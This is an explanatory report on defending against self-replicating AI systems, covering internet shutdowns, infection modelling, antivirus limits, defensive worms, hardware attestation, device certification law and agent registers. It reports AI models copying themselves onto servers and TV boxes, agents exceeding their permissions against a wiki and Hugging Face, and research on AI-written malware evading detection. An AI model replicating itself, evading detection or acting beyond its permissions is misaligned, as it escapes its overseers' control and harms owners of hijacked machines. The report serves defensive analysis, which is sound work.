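If ordinary takedowns failed against a dangerous AI, a government might consider drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that one country could in principle take quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. Its scenario is an AI that has spread across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to human well-being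 or the continuity of government. None of the replicators in the 2026 experiments comes close to fitting that description.

Shutting down the internet could involve interfering with the protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic. According to a summary by 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, the internet has so many cables and so much redundancy that disconnecting it completely could be practically impossible. Engineers designed it to route traffic around failures, and it would route around a deliberate shutdown in the same way.

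Even a successful network shutdown would only pause the AI's spread. It would stop copies from reaching new hosts and disconnect the parts of any model split across locations. A complete copy on one machine would keep running and could resume spreading once the connection returned. Defenders would lose the network they need to send patches, share findings and clean machines remotely. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers would lose it too.

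A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. The United States observed this effect in 1962, when it detonated a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Using such a pulse against an AI would destroy electronics that people depend on across whole regions. It also might not destroy every copy, because weights on a disk in a shielded building or on another continent would survive.

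According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the RAND paper finds that none of the three options is reliable, each could cause catastrophic collateral damage, and some could provoke nuclear retaliation. The AI tools could amount to a defensive worm that might also get out of control, even though they sound like the mildest option.

### Eradication or suppression

Eradication means that no copy is running and none can restart. Suppression means that defenders keep the number of copies small enough to live with. Anthropic seems to expect suppression. In its October post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, it recommends making systems harder to infect but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

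For devices that nobody can patch, the growth equations give an idea of where suppression would settle. A cleaned TV box is as vulnerable as before, so the replicator can take it again. Infections then level off when the share of vulnerable devices with an infection reaches

i* = 1 − 1/(βL)

where β is again the contact rate and L the average lifetime of an infection. Suppose infections would double every three days if nobody intervened. If defenders clean the average device after ten days, 57 per cent of the vulnerable devices are infected at any time. At five days the share falls to 13 per cent, and at four and a half days to 4 per cent. Below about 4.3 days the infection dies out. In a pool of two million devices, those shares correspond to about 1.1 million, 270,000 and 76,000 infections.

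A small improvement near the threshold therefore has a large effect. Recalls help in the same way, because a replicator that searches at random finds targets less often when fewer devices are vulnerable. With clean-up at five days, replacing 14 per cent of the vulnerable boxes with secure ones would be enough to make the infection decline instead of persisting at 13 per cent. The model assumes that every device is equally easy to clean, which is not true of the XCPE boxes, and it ignores weights stored offline that somebody could launch again.

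The danger from a surviving population depends on what it can do with its hardware. Suppose a takedown of a Kimwolf-sized replicator leaves 1 per cent of the devices, or 20,000 boxes. At the speeds Anthropic measured, they could run about 1,300 copies of Gemma and produce about 45 million tokens a day in total. That is enough for 150,000 fraudulent messages a day at 300 tokens each. But each copy would produce only about 34,000 tokens a day, so it would need a month for a million-token task, such as a long attempt to break into a well-defended company.

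Some harm needs almost no computing power. One per cent of the flood that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru and Kimwolf would still be 314 gigabits per second, enough to knock many unprotected websites offline. Such an attack relies on the devices' internet connections, and the model only has to choose the target. Even a slow copy could also do serious damage if it held the login details of a widely used software provider.

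The quality of the remaining machines can matter more than their number. By a rough comparison of chip speeds, a hundred forgotten A100s would have about 80 times the output of those 20,000 TV boxes, and each A100 could run a whole copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Defenders with limited time should therefore clear GPU hosts first, even if household devices make up nearly all infections.

Steady pressure would also favour slow, quiet copies, because a replicator has to trade stealth against speed, as TechRadar reports from Anthropic's post. These copies would do less harm each day but be the hardest to find, and any of them could switch to a more capable open-weight model when a developer published one that ran on its hardware.

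## Antivirus methods against replicating AI

Defenders have to recognise a replicating AI on a machine before they can remove it or stop it from returning. Antivirus software has detected ordinary malware since the 1980s, but its methods suit some parts of a replicating AI better than others. Many of the household devices in Anthropic's scenario can't run antivirus software.

### How antivirus software recognises malware

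The simplest method is to match known files. A security company calculates a hash of each malicious file it finds, a short string of characters that depends on every byte in the file. The antivirus program hashes each file on a customer's machine and looks up the result in the company's list. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so false alarms are rare. But changing one byte produces a completely different hash, so an attacker can avoid a match with almost no effort.

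A signature can match many versions of a program because it describes a pattern they share. Analysts often write signatures as rules in a language called YARA. A rule might flag any small script that contains three of five suspicious phrases. Antivirus products also score files on general features, often with machine learning, which can catch malware nobody has seen before.

Behavioural detection starts once a program is running. The antivirus software records which files the program opens, which other programs it starts and where it connects, then stops it or isolates the machine if the combination looks dangerous. This also works on new malware, but the malware may do some damage before it is detected.

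### Cohen's proof

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, built a computer virus as an experiment for a security seminar. In each of five trials on a shared Unix system, it gave him full control in under an hour. He then proved that no program could detect every virus.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

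1. Suppose a program D can examine any program and always correctly returns "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P's own code.
3. If D returns "virus", P does nothing. If D returns "not a virus", P infects another program.
4. In the first case P never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong. In the second case P is a virus, and D was wrong again.

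So D cannot exist. The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

Detecting viruses by watching their behaviour has the same problem as detecting them by reading their code. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a machine can run. A compiler meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, which it does only when given certain inputs. To know in advance whether it will, a detector has to judge those inputs by their appearance, and the first proof shows that this can't be done without error.

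### A virus that no program can detect perfectly

Cohen's theorem still allows each virus to have its own perfect detector. David Chess and Steve White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have none. If A stands for a detection program and V for a virus, the two results differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- Cohen: for every A there is a V that A does not detect perfectly (∀A ∃V).
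- Chess and White: there is a V that no A detects perfectly (∃V ∀A).

Chess and White treat a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. The set has one member if the virus copies itself exactly, and more if it changes its code. Their definition also covers worms that spread as separate programs, so it fits a replicating AI better than Cohen's does.

Their example, W, contains a small, replaceable subroutine. Each copy of W runs the subroutine on its own code and exits if the result is "true". Otherwise, it makes a new copy with a random program in place of the subroutine.

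Take any program C that is meant to detect W. Since the replacement is random, one possible version of W has C as its subroutine. If C returns "true" for this version, the version exits without spreading, so C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the version spreads and C has missed it. An analyst could therefore have a sample of W, understand it completely, and still be unable to write an error-free detector for it.

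Chess and White expected their result to have little immediate practical effect, because no customer would complain if an antivirus program flagged the harmless version. That version is almost identical to a working virus and is very unlikely to be on anyone's computer.

### What the theorems leave open

Both proofs rule out only a detector that never makes a mistake on any possible program, so a detector could still catch a known family of malware with few false alarms. Cohen gives the example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A program that checks the first line stops it, until the attacker changes the line to 123456. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) points out that Cohen had already described signatures and behavioural detection, and expected both to make errors.

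A defender who tolerates false alarms can avoid all misses by blocking every program that is not on an approved list. This would block P whether or not it was harmful. Such a list suits a cash machine that runs the same few programs for years, but it works much less well on a software developer's computer, because the developer creates new programs every day.

Defenders can also limit damage without identifying the virus. Cohen proposed counting how many times information had passed from user to user and making it unusable beyond a set number. A virus could then travel only that many steps from its source. He conceded that tracking information precisely would take too much computation, and that cruder versions would gradually stop people from sharing legitimate work.

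His limited measurements of sharing on a Unix system suggested an easier defense. A small number of users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting only them could slow a virus greatly. For a replicating AI, the equivalent would be to protect machines with large GPUs first.

### Matching the parts of a replicator

The weights file is the easiest part of a replicating AI to recognise. It takes up many gigabytes, and most downloads of a published model are identical. A security company could calculate the hashes of the main open-weight models and add them to the list its antivirus software checks files against.

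A scanner that looks for the file hashes of known models would miss altered copies. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly and quantisation rounds them, and either gives the file a new hash. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps the same number and size of layers, and its weights stay close to the original values. A scanner could usually tell that it derives from a published model by comparing a few thousand weights from each. Encrypting the file would hide the weights on disk, but they have to be readable in memory while the model runs.

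Recognising a model does not show whether the machine's owner wants it there. An organisation can deal with this by listing the machines allowed to hold models. If a hospital runs AI on three servers and a weights file appears on a fourth, staff should investigate immediately, even if the model is a legitimate one. This should work well in offices but poorly in data centres that rent out GPUs, because customers there install new models all the time.

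The software that runs the model is also legitimate, and an antivirus product that deleted it would soon lose customers. Cryptocurrency mining programs pose a similar problem, because some owners install them deliberately and intruders install them to profit from other people's hardware. Antivirus products often label such programs "potentially unwanted" and let the owner decide. The same label would suit inference software, because an owner who has never installed a model will know on seeing it that something is wrong.

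The harness is a better target for signatures because it is written specifically for replication. If an early replicator copies its harness unchanged, defenders could use one captured copy to write a signature that detects the rest. But a more capable replicator could rewrite its harness for every new machine.

The commands that the model issues are the hardest part to match, because it can write new ones for each target and enter them directly, without saving a file for a scanner to examine. The effects of those commands vary less, because a replicator that carries its own weights always has to reach another machine, get a large file onto it and start a model there. Antivirus software can use behavioural rules to look for that sequence.

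Behavioural detection is difficult because many developers now use AI agents that run freshly written commands all day, so a model giving instructions to a computer is not suspicious in itself. Nobody has measured how well such detection would work against a replicating AI, because the targets in the main experiments did not have it.

### How often antivirus software misses AI-written malware

The available measurements cover ordinary malware that AI has written or altered. They show how much variety a model can produce, which matters if a replicating AI rewrites its harness.

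The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has cited a figure of 39 per cent for the share of AI-written malware that evades detection. The figure comes from Arctic Wolf, a security company that collected 22,331 files from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. When Arctic Wolf collected the files, no signature-based antivirus product had flagged any of that 39 per cent, while 40 or more products had flagged 16 per cent of the files.

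This is weak evidence that AI helps malware evade detection, because Arctic Wolf gives no figure for new malware written by people. The company also selected the files using rules meant to detect signs of AI authorship, and 30 per cent of the matches came from a rule for emoji in script files. People can also put emoji in scripts, and some of the files did not work. The figure was also measured when the files were collected, before security companies had had time to respond.

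Arctic Wolf ran some of the samples in a laboratory and found that their behaviour remained visible. Its own product blocked most of them before they ran, but an independent test would be more convincing because the company sells that product. About 7 per cent of the files contained access keys for AI companies' models, and the companies could revoke those keys.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) compared ten Windows malware programs with altered versions of them. An open-weight model rewrote parts of each program's source code in six different ways, and researchers corrected the errors that stopped the results from running. Of the 618 variants, 73 per cent triggered fewer antivirus products than the original did. The detection rate fell by an average of 31 per cent for one simple program and 10 to 15 per cent for three more complex ones. These reductions were modest and took human help, but variants of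 some programs fooled a machine-learning detector much more often, in up to 91 per cent of cases.

*MalGEN* (2025) tested programs that small AI models had written from scratch. Eight models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters produced 977 working files in 1,920 attempts. VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 75 antivirus products, returned no detections for 45.7 per cent of them. Seven standard classifiers, trained on the behaviour of ordinary malware and harmless software, were 85 to 94 per cent accurate on ordinary test files and 65 to 78 per cent accurate on the AI-written programs, so they still caught most of these programs.

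The most encouraging result for defenders comes from Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a test program with four parts: one to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them out and one to run the other three. Every prompt described what the program should do, and for half the versions it also listed earlier versions and included an instruction to write something different.

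The second half varied widely. Each of the 100 versions used a different encryption design, and for three of the four parts, a standard method for grouping related malware left 88 to 93 per cent of the versions ungrouped. Yet Hortea and colleagues could detect every version of each part with one to three fixed signatures, because the parts had to call one another by agreed names and the model never changed those names.

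That success depended partly on the experiment's design, which divided the program into parts with fixed connections. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program written as a single piece would lack those connections. A tested version cost only $0.41 to $0.73, so an attacker could afford a new one for every victim. The attacker could also check each version against the defenders' tools before using it, which is a much more practical way to evade detection than the constructions in the theorems.

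Hortea and colleagues doubt that small models can do this yet. They tried seven on the file-finding part, and the best, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code in 5 per cent of its attempts. The higher success rates in *MalGEN* don't necessarily contradict this, because *MalGEN* counted a file as a success if it could run, whereas Hortea and colleagues also tested whether the code worked as intended. Neither study tried open-weight models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that replicated in the Palisade tests.

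### Devices without antivirus software

These detection rates apply only to machines that run security software. Many routers, cameras and TV boxes have too little memory for it and give the owner no way to install it. Some also stop receiving updates soon after they are sold. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy estimates in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (2026) that hundreds of millions of embedded devices cannot easily be upgraded and will run vulnerable software essentially forever.

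A home router or an internet provider can screen traffic for these devices, but neither can detect which programs are running on them. Restarting a device removes only malware held in memory, so restarting the XCPE boxes would not have cleaned them.

### Immune systems and defensive worms

In the 1990s, IBM researchers designed a "computer immune system" to respond to new viruses faster than human analysts could. When a customer's machine detected suspicious activity, it would send a sample to a laboratory. There, software would infect decoy programs with the virus, work out a signature and a way to remove the virus, and send both to other customers. IBM said in 1997 that the process took minutes, and planned to add the system to its antivirus product.

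The design also borrowed the idea of fighting replication with replication. A machine that found a virus would alert its neighbours, and any neighbour that was also infected would pass on the alert. The alerts would follow the path of the virus, but only to machines whose owners had installed the system.

A response within minutes would be fast enough even against a replicator that doubled every 54 minutes, provided that the copies shared something a signature could match. The researchers also worried about an "auto-immune response", in which the system attacks legitimate software. A mistaken signature for inference software could disable thousands of lawful AI services within minutes.

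Defensive worms enter machines without their owners' permission. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Within about a week, another worm, Welchia, was using the same flaw to enter machines, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. Its author may have meant well, but Welchia congested many networks as it searched for vulnerable machines, and it restarted computers without warning.

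Hajime, discovered in 2016, did something similar on connected household devices. It got in through default passwords, as Mirai did, and then closed some of the network ports that Mirai used. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be securing systems, and researchers found no attack code in Hajime. However, the protection disappeared when the device restarted, and the author could have sent new instructions to the whole network at any time.

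Madhavapeddy proposed a modern version in April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find unknown flaws and combine several of them into one attack. He suggests that leading AI models write "beneficial attacks" that would break into old devices and make them safe. Defensive software spread around the internet would receive reports of a new flaw and protect nearby machines within seconds, before a hostile worm reached them. He calls these defences "antibotty networks", after antibodies, and had described the idea in a speculative paper in 2025.

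Speed is the best argument for his proposal. Cohen observed in 1984 that if a system keeps running while defenders clean it, removal generally has to spread faster than the virus. Suppose a replicator has 1,000 copies when defenders release one copy of a protective program, and neither can enter a machine that the other has reached. If both double every three days, the replicator will end up with about a thousand times as many machines. To catch up within 30 days, the protective program would have to double every day and a half.

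Defenders could probably spread a protective program faster than an AI could replicate. The program needs no language model on the device, so it could be a few megabytes and spread in minutes, while Anthropic estimates that a replicator would need days to set up each copy on household hardware. Defenders could also start from thousands of their own servers instead of one.

The harder objections are about damage and permission. If a repair disabled one device in a thousand, applying it to 100 million devices would break 100,000 of them. Most might be TV boxes, but some could be alarms or medical equipment. Madhavapeddy mentions pacemakers among the devices that AI could treat without access to their source code, but nobody should test an unrequested repair on a pacemaker that someone needs to stay alive.

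Good intentions also provide little legal protection. Computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain depend largely on whether an intruder had authorisation, which the device's owner has not given. An update to Madhavapeddy's post describes a software maintainer who wanted to fix a flaw on millions of devices and had the technical means, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal.

A court could authorise such repairs, as in the PlugX case, though its order would not cover devices abroad. Internet providers may find it simpler to repair routers that they own and manage remotely, because they can send an update without breaking in. In their worm study, Guan and colleagues propose adapting the worm to find and patch flaws, which an organisation could lawfully do on its own network.

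### AI-assisted patching

Patching flaws before a replicator appears would avoid most of these problems. AI can help find a flaw, write the patch and test it. But somebody still has to release the patch, and machine owners have to install it.

Installing a patch can easily take longer than the time AI saves in preparing it. During the Code Red outbreak, most machines took 16 days to get the patch. If the manufacturer had needed ten days to prepare it, an AI that did the work in an hour would have cut the total delay from 26 days to 16. That was more than twenty years ago, and automatic updates have since made installation much faster on many computers and phones, but they don't help devices whose manufacturers no longer issue updates.

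Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to use new security advisories within days could outpace most organisations' patching. Finding flaws faster could therefore make organisations that update slowly less safe, at least for a while. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted security partners under Project Glasswing. Madhavapeddy supports the restriction, but complains that he cannot use the model to protect the open-source software he maintains.

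Patching can stop an outbreak without reaching every device. With a doubling time of three days and an average clean-up time of ten days, a replicator that searches at random cannot grow if at least 57 per cent of vulnerable devices are secure before it starts. But a replicator that improvises its attacks needs only one unpatched flaw on a device. If each device has three flaws and owners install each patch 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 51 per cent of devices (0.8³) will be fully patched, and the outbreak can still grow.

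Varying the software could make the remaining flaws less useful. Madhavapeddy suggests that AI could generate millions of slightly different versions of a program, all meeting the same specification, so that an attack on one might fail on another. This would work best against worms with fixed attacks. A replicating AI could adapt to each version, but doing so would slow it down. Manufacturers would also have to test patches for all those versions, which could delay their release.

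AI models can work directly on compiled software, so writing a repair for an abandoned device may no longer be the main obstacle. Many devices accept only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. If the manufacturer has closed or refuses to sign the repair, the owner may be able to install it only through the kind of flaw that a replicator would use.

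## Certifying devices, software and AI agents

A signature check can keep a replicating AI off a well-maintained device, though the same check also prevents owners from installing their own repairs on abandoned devices. People call this check certification, but they use the word for three different things: a chip's report of which software it has loaded (attestation), a manufacturer's declaration that a device meets a security standard, and a register's record of who is responsible for an AI agent.

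Certification applies before a program starts, a device goes on sale or someone agrees to deal with an agent, so it doesn't depend on detecting an outbreak. A machine can check a signature in a fraction of a second, while no replicator in the experiments doubled in less than about an hour. But it could take many years before enough machines check signatures.

### From a key in the chip to a running program

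To sign a program, a developer calculates its hash and combines the hash with a private key, a long secret number, to produce a signature. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The device hashes the program it has received and won't run it if the signature isn't valid for that hash.

An intruder could get around this by replacing the software that does the checking, so the first check has to happen somewhere an intruder can't alter. In a system called secure boot, the manufacturer fixes a public key in the chip itself. When the machine starts:

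1. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system.
2. The boot loader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks each program before running it.

Each stage passes control to the next only if the check succeeds. Many computers stop after step 2 and let their owners run any program. Games consoles and Apple's phones continue to step 3.

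Attestation follows the same stages but records them. As each piece of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, h, and updates a protected value, r, by the rule

r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. No command can set r directly. The only practical way to reach the expected final value is to load exactly the expected software in the expected order. As in a location check, someone sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with r, using a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.

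Unlike a signature check, which can stop a program by itself, attestation only reports what software a machine is running, so someone else has to withhold something from machines that report the wrong software. An AI company could encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to machines that attest to approved software. A thief who took the file, or a model that copied out its own weights, would then have 100 GB of data that no other machine could decrypt. This could work well for closed models, but it has no effect on weights that are already public. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that confidential computing in current chips is probably not secure against everything a state could try.

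### A machine that runs only approved models

Ordinary code signing would not prevent replication on a GPU server, because it checks programs and model weights are data. A signed inference program will load any weights file in the right format. The machine would also have to hash the weights and check the result against a list of approved models. Hashing a 54 GB file at two gigabytes per second would take 27 seconds.

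Suppose a replicator gains administrator rights on such a server and copies over a version of Qwen3.6-27B retrained not to refuse requests. The altered file has a different hash, so the server doesn't run it. If the chain of checks begins in the hardware and has no flaws, administrator rights can't bypass it, and the attempt fails even if nobody notices the intruder.

Partial adoption would still slow an outbreak. If 90 per cent of suitable servers had this check and the replicator searched at random, a doubling time of 54 minutes would become nine hours. At 99 per cent, it would become almost four days, which would give a good security team a chance to respond. A replicator that could tell which servers lacked the check would be slowed much less.

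The approved list is a bigger problem. Unmodified Qwen3.6-27B has many lawful users, so leaving it off the list would be very unpopular, yet it refused in only 11 of 59 runs in the Palisade tests. Its prompt and harness turn it into a replicator, and the prompt is only text. Machines could be set to require a signed harness too, but an approved coding agent with a hostile prompt can issue many of the same commands. Checking weights also would not stop copies that carry only a harness and query a model elsewhere.

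The check would work best on devices that have no reason to run a language model. For example, a TV box that ran only programs signed by its manufacturer would block inference software.

### Where the chain breaks

A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, but that person may have stolen it. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, included drivers with valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies whose keys the attackers had apparently stolen. Researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, and the authority that had certified Realtek's key revoked the certificate about a month later. The next day, researchers found the version signed with JMicron's key.

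Approved software can also have flaws. In 2023, researchers at the security company ESET described BlackLotus, malware that got past secure boot on fully updated Windows computers by installing an old, flawed Microsoft boot loader. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but the old version still had a valid signature. Revoking it risked leaving some computers and recovery discs unable to start. An AI that is good at finding flaws would have many signed programs to search, and each one remains usable until somebody revokes it.

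Attestation keys can leak as well. In 2018 researchers used a processor flaw they named Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from Intel chips. An attacker with such a key can produce a convincing report that a machine is running software it isn't.

General-purpose machines are even harder to protect this way. Programmers run new, unsigned code all day. Training changes a model's weights at every step, so nobody can approve them in advance, and a company that fine-tunes a model produces a file that is not on any approved list. Secure boot on personal computers handles a similar problem by letting owners add their own keys. To stop an intruder from doing the same, a manufacturer can require someone to confirm the change at the machine. That is reasonable for one desktop computer but not for a data centre that rents thousands of GPUs to people in other countries, so the machines a replicator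 most needs are among the hardest to lock down.

### Certified and uncertified TV boxes

Volný reports that the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment lacked Google's Play Protect certification. Any company can build such boxes on Android's open-source code without Google's approval. According to Tom's Guide's *Over 1 million Android devices infected with password-stealing, pre-installed botnet malware*, Google says it has no security test results for such devices. Google also cannot remove malware from them.

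In Anthropic's spreading test, the copies spread through Android's debugging interface, a route that standard Android would have closed. Standard Android keeps the interface off until the owner enables it in a developer menu, and the owner must approve each new computer that connects. Some cheap boxes ship with the interface already open. According to Google (2025), all the devices in BadBox 2.0, the botnet that prompted its 2025 lawsuit, were uncertified.

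Some of the boxes in the XCPE botnet, however, carried Google's certification, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Videostrong, disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after a device first started, so Google's tests missed it. The backdoor then switched off Play Protect's checks on new apps. Signed firmware would have offered no protection, because the company accused of adding the malware also made the firmware.

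Google has since tightened its firmware checks. But as Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* points out, the banned company can still build boxes on open-source Android, which Google doesn't test.

### Security standards in law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of sale for almost any product that connects to a device or network, wherever its maker is based. Its requirements take effect in stages.

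| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 11 December 2027 | The main security duties |

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and handle security flaws for at least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Importers must confirm that the manufacturer has assessed the product and prepared the paperwork. Shops and other distributors must check for the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Any of these businesses that has reason to believe a product doesn't meet the rules must stop selling it. If the manufacturer closes down, importers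 and distributors must tell the authorities and, as far as they can, the product's owners. This notice helps owners decide to replace the device but doesn't provide them with a patch.

These certifications mostly involve checking documents. They should remove carelessly made products, such as a box with an open debugging interface, from honest shops. They would probably not have exposed XCPE, whose maker got past Google's own tests.

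The reporting duty already covers products sold years ago. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. If a replicator doubled every three days, it would grow by about a quarter during a one-day wait, which is tolerable. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer learns of the flaw, and the weeks lost in the 2026 incidents were mostly lost before that point or because AI companies were slow to disclose. A manufacturer is also unlikely to report a flaw it planted.

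Old devices are the larger gap. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Suppose a replicator doubles every three days, and owners replace 15 per cent of the remaining old, vulnerable devices with secure ones each year. If clean-up takes five days, 14 per cent of devices need to be secure, which would take about 11 months to reach. If clean-up takes ten days, 57 per cent need to be secure, which would take more than five years, until early 2033. Even these estimates assume that the rest of the world adopts the same rules, because a replicator can spread from devices in any country.

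Other countries have not gone as far. Since April 2024 Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates, though it sets no minimum period. Singapore has labelled devices on a four-level scale since 2020, but only Wi-Fi routers must carry a label. The top level requires an independent laboratory to try to break into the device. The United States launched a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in January 2025, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew that December.

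A voluntary label works only if buyers will pay for security, and the owner of a hijacked TV box often has no reason to, because the box still plays films and the harm falls on other people. A legal minimum security standard is therefore likely to do more against replicators than a label, provided that authorities also enforce it against small overseas sellers.

### Identity papers for agents

An agent register would give each AI agent an identifier, a key pair and an entry naming the person or company responsible for it. When the agent contacted a bank or cloud provider, it would sign its request with the private key. The bank or provider would check the signature and look up the entry. If the agent misbehaved, the register's operator could revoke the agent's identifier, and every service that consulted the register would then refuse its requests.

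*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing protocols can already establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper proposes tying every registered AI system to an identified legal person and attaching legal terms that software would evaluate each time the agent acts. Withdrawing the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch".

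They count a copy that an agent makes of itself as an AI agent too, which raises the question of how to identify copies. Suppose a travel company runs 20 copies of a booking agent. If they all share one identifier, a hotel can't tell which copy made a fraudulent booking, and revoking the identifier stops all 20. If each copy has its own, the register can stop the faulty one without stopping the rest, but someone has to issue the identifiers. The company could do so automatically with a master key, up to a limit set by the register, and any copy beyond that limit would have no identifier.

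Under this arrangement, an agent could still copy its private key along with its weights, so a thousand copies could all present the same identity. Keeping the key in a chip that signs requests but never releases it would solve most of the problem. The chip could also be set to sign only when the machine is running the registered software, which would combine attestation with registration. A copy on someone else's server would then have no identity to present.

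Being unregistered would only hinder a replicator when it tried to rent a machine, open an account or get paid through an organisation that required registration. It wouldn't stop a replicator from breaking into a server through a vulnerable web application. Even if 95 of 100 cloud providers refused unregistered agents, a replicator could go to the other five, much as Claude Mythos 5 eventually found an email provider that would let it sign up.

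Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, but they list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and leave a formal threat model and practical tests for later work. An unregistered agent can also pretend to be a person. To exclude such agents, a service would have to make its human customers prove they are human, so many innocent people would lose some privacy.

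Identifiers would be more useful for lawful agents that misbehave, as in most of the 2026 incidents. If OpenAI's agents had presented identifiers when they posted on the German wiki, its moderators could have contacted the company in June instead of deleting pages for weeks. Knowing who is responsible also makes legal action possible. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already acknowledged.

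### Programs that carry their own proof

Signatures and registers show who vouches for a program. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, lets a machine check that a program will obey a stated rule. The supplier sends a mathematical proof of this with the program, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program.

Suppose the rule is that a program may write only to memory slots 0 to 99. The supplier sends this program:

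```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    write 0 to slot i
    i = i + 1
```

The proof rests on the claim that i is between 0 and 100 whenever the machine reaches the "while" line. The checker confirms three steps:

1. The claim is true at the start, because i is 0.
2. The program enters the loop only if i is less than 100. At the moment of writing, i is therefore between 0 and 99, as the rule requires.
3. Adding 1 leaves i between 1 and 100, so the claim is still true when the machine returns to the "while" line.

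If someone changed "<" to "≤", the program would also write to slot 100. Step 2 would fail, and the machine would reject the program. A stolen key wouldn't help an attacker here, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

Proof checking is compatible with Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus, because a proof checker never has to determine whether an arbitrary program is harmful. It rejects everything that arrives without a valid proof, including plenty of harmless software.

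In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the idea to all AI infrastructure. Under a global standard, powerful chips and operating systems would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance, with stricter rules for greater risks. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them. They want the hardware to prevent several dangers, including self-replication by rogue systems. They also suggest giving AI programs an expiry date, enforced by a clock in the chip, and limiting where a program can run. Both rules would help against replicators, since a forgotten copy would eventually stop without anyone having to find it.

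An obvious objection is that nobody can yet state the required property for a large model, let alone prove it. "Never replicates" leaves unclear whether the rule covers a backup made by an engineer, or a copy made by a person whom the model persuaded. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates the proposal, collects more general doubts, including that proving anything significant about extremely complex systems is probably impossible, and that a proof about the real world depends on assumptions about physics and the environment that may be wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds that present techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI models are inadequate for verifying the models reliably to other parties.

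Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people don't need to understand the model or even the proof. An AI can search for the proof, and people need to trust only the rule and the proof checker. The checker can be very short, and one for general mathematics is about 300 lines of code. By 2022 an AI system could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so their argument that an AI can search for the proof is stronger now than when they made it.

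They also argue that if no proof exists that a system has a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is true in principle for a machine with finite memory, but the shortest proof could be far too long for anyone to find or check. An 80 GB chip has 2^(640 billion) possible memory states. Failure to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

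In their reply, the authors concede that they expect the programs in their scheme generally not to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would write ordinary code, or extract a trained network's knowledge and turn it into code, and people would run that. Hardware that ran only such code would stop Qwen3.6-27B from replicating, but it also would not run practically any language model that people use today. Nobody has shown that ordinary code can match what those models do.

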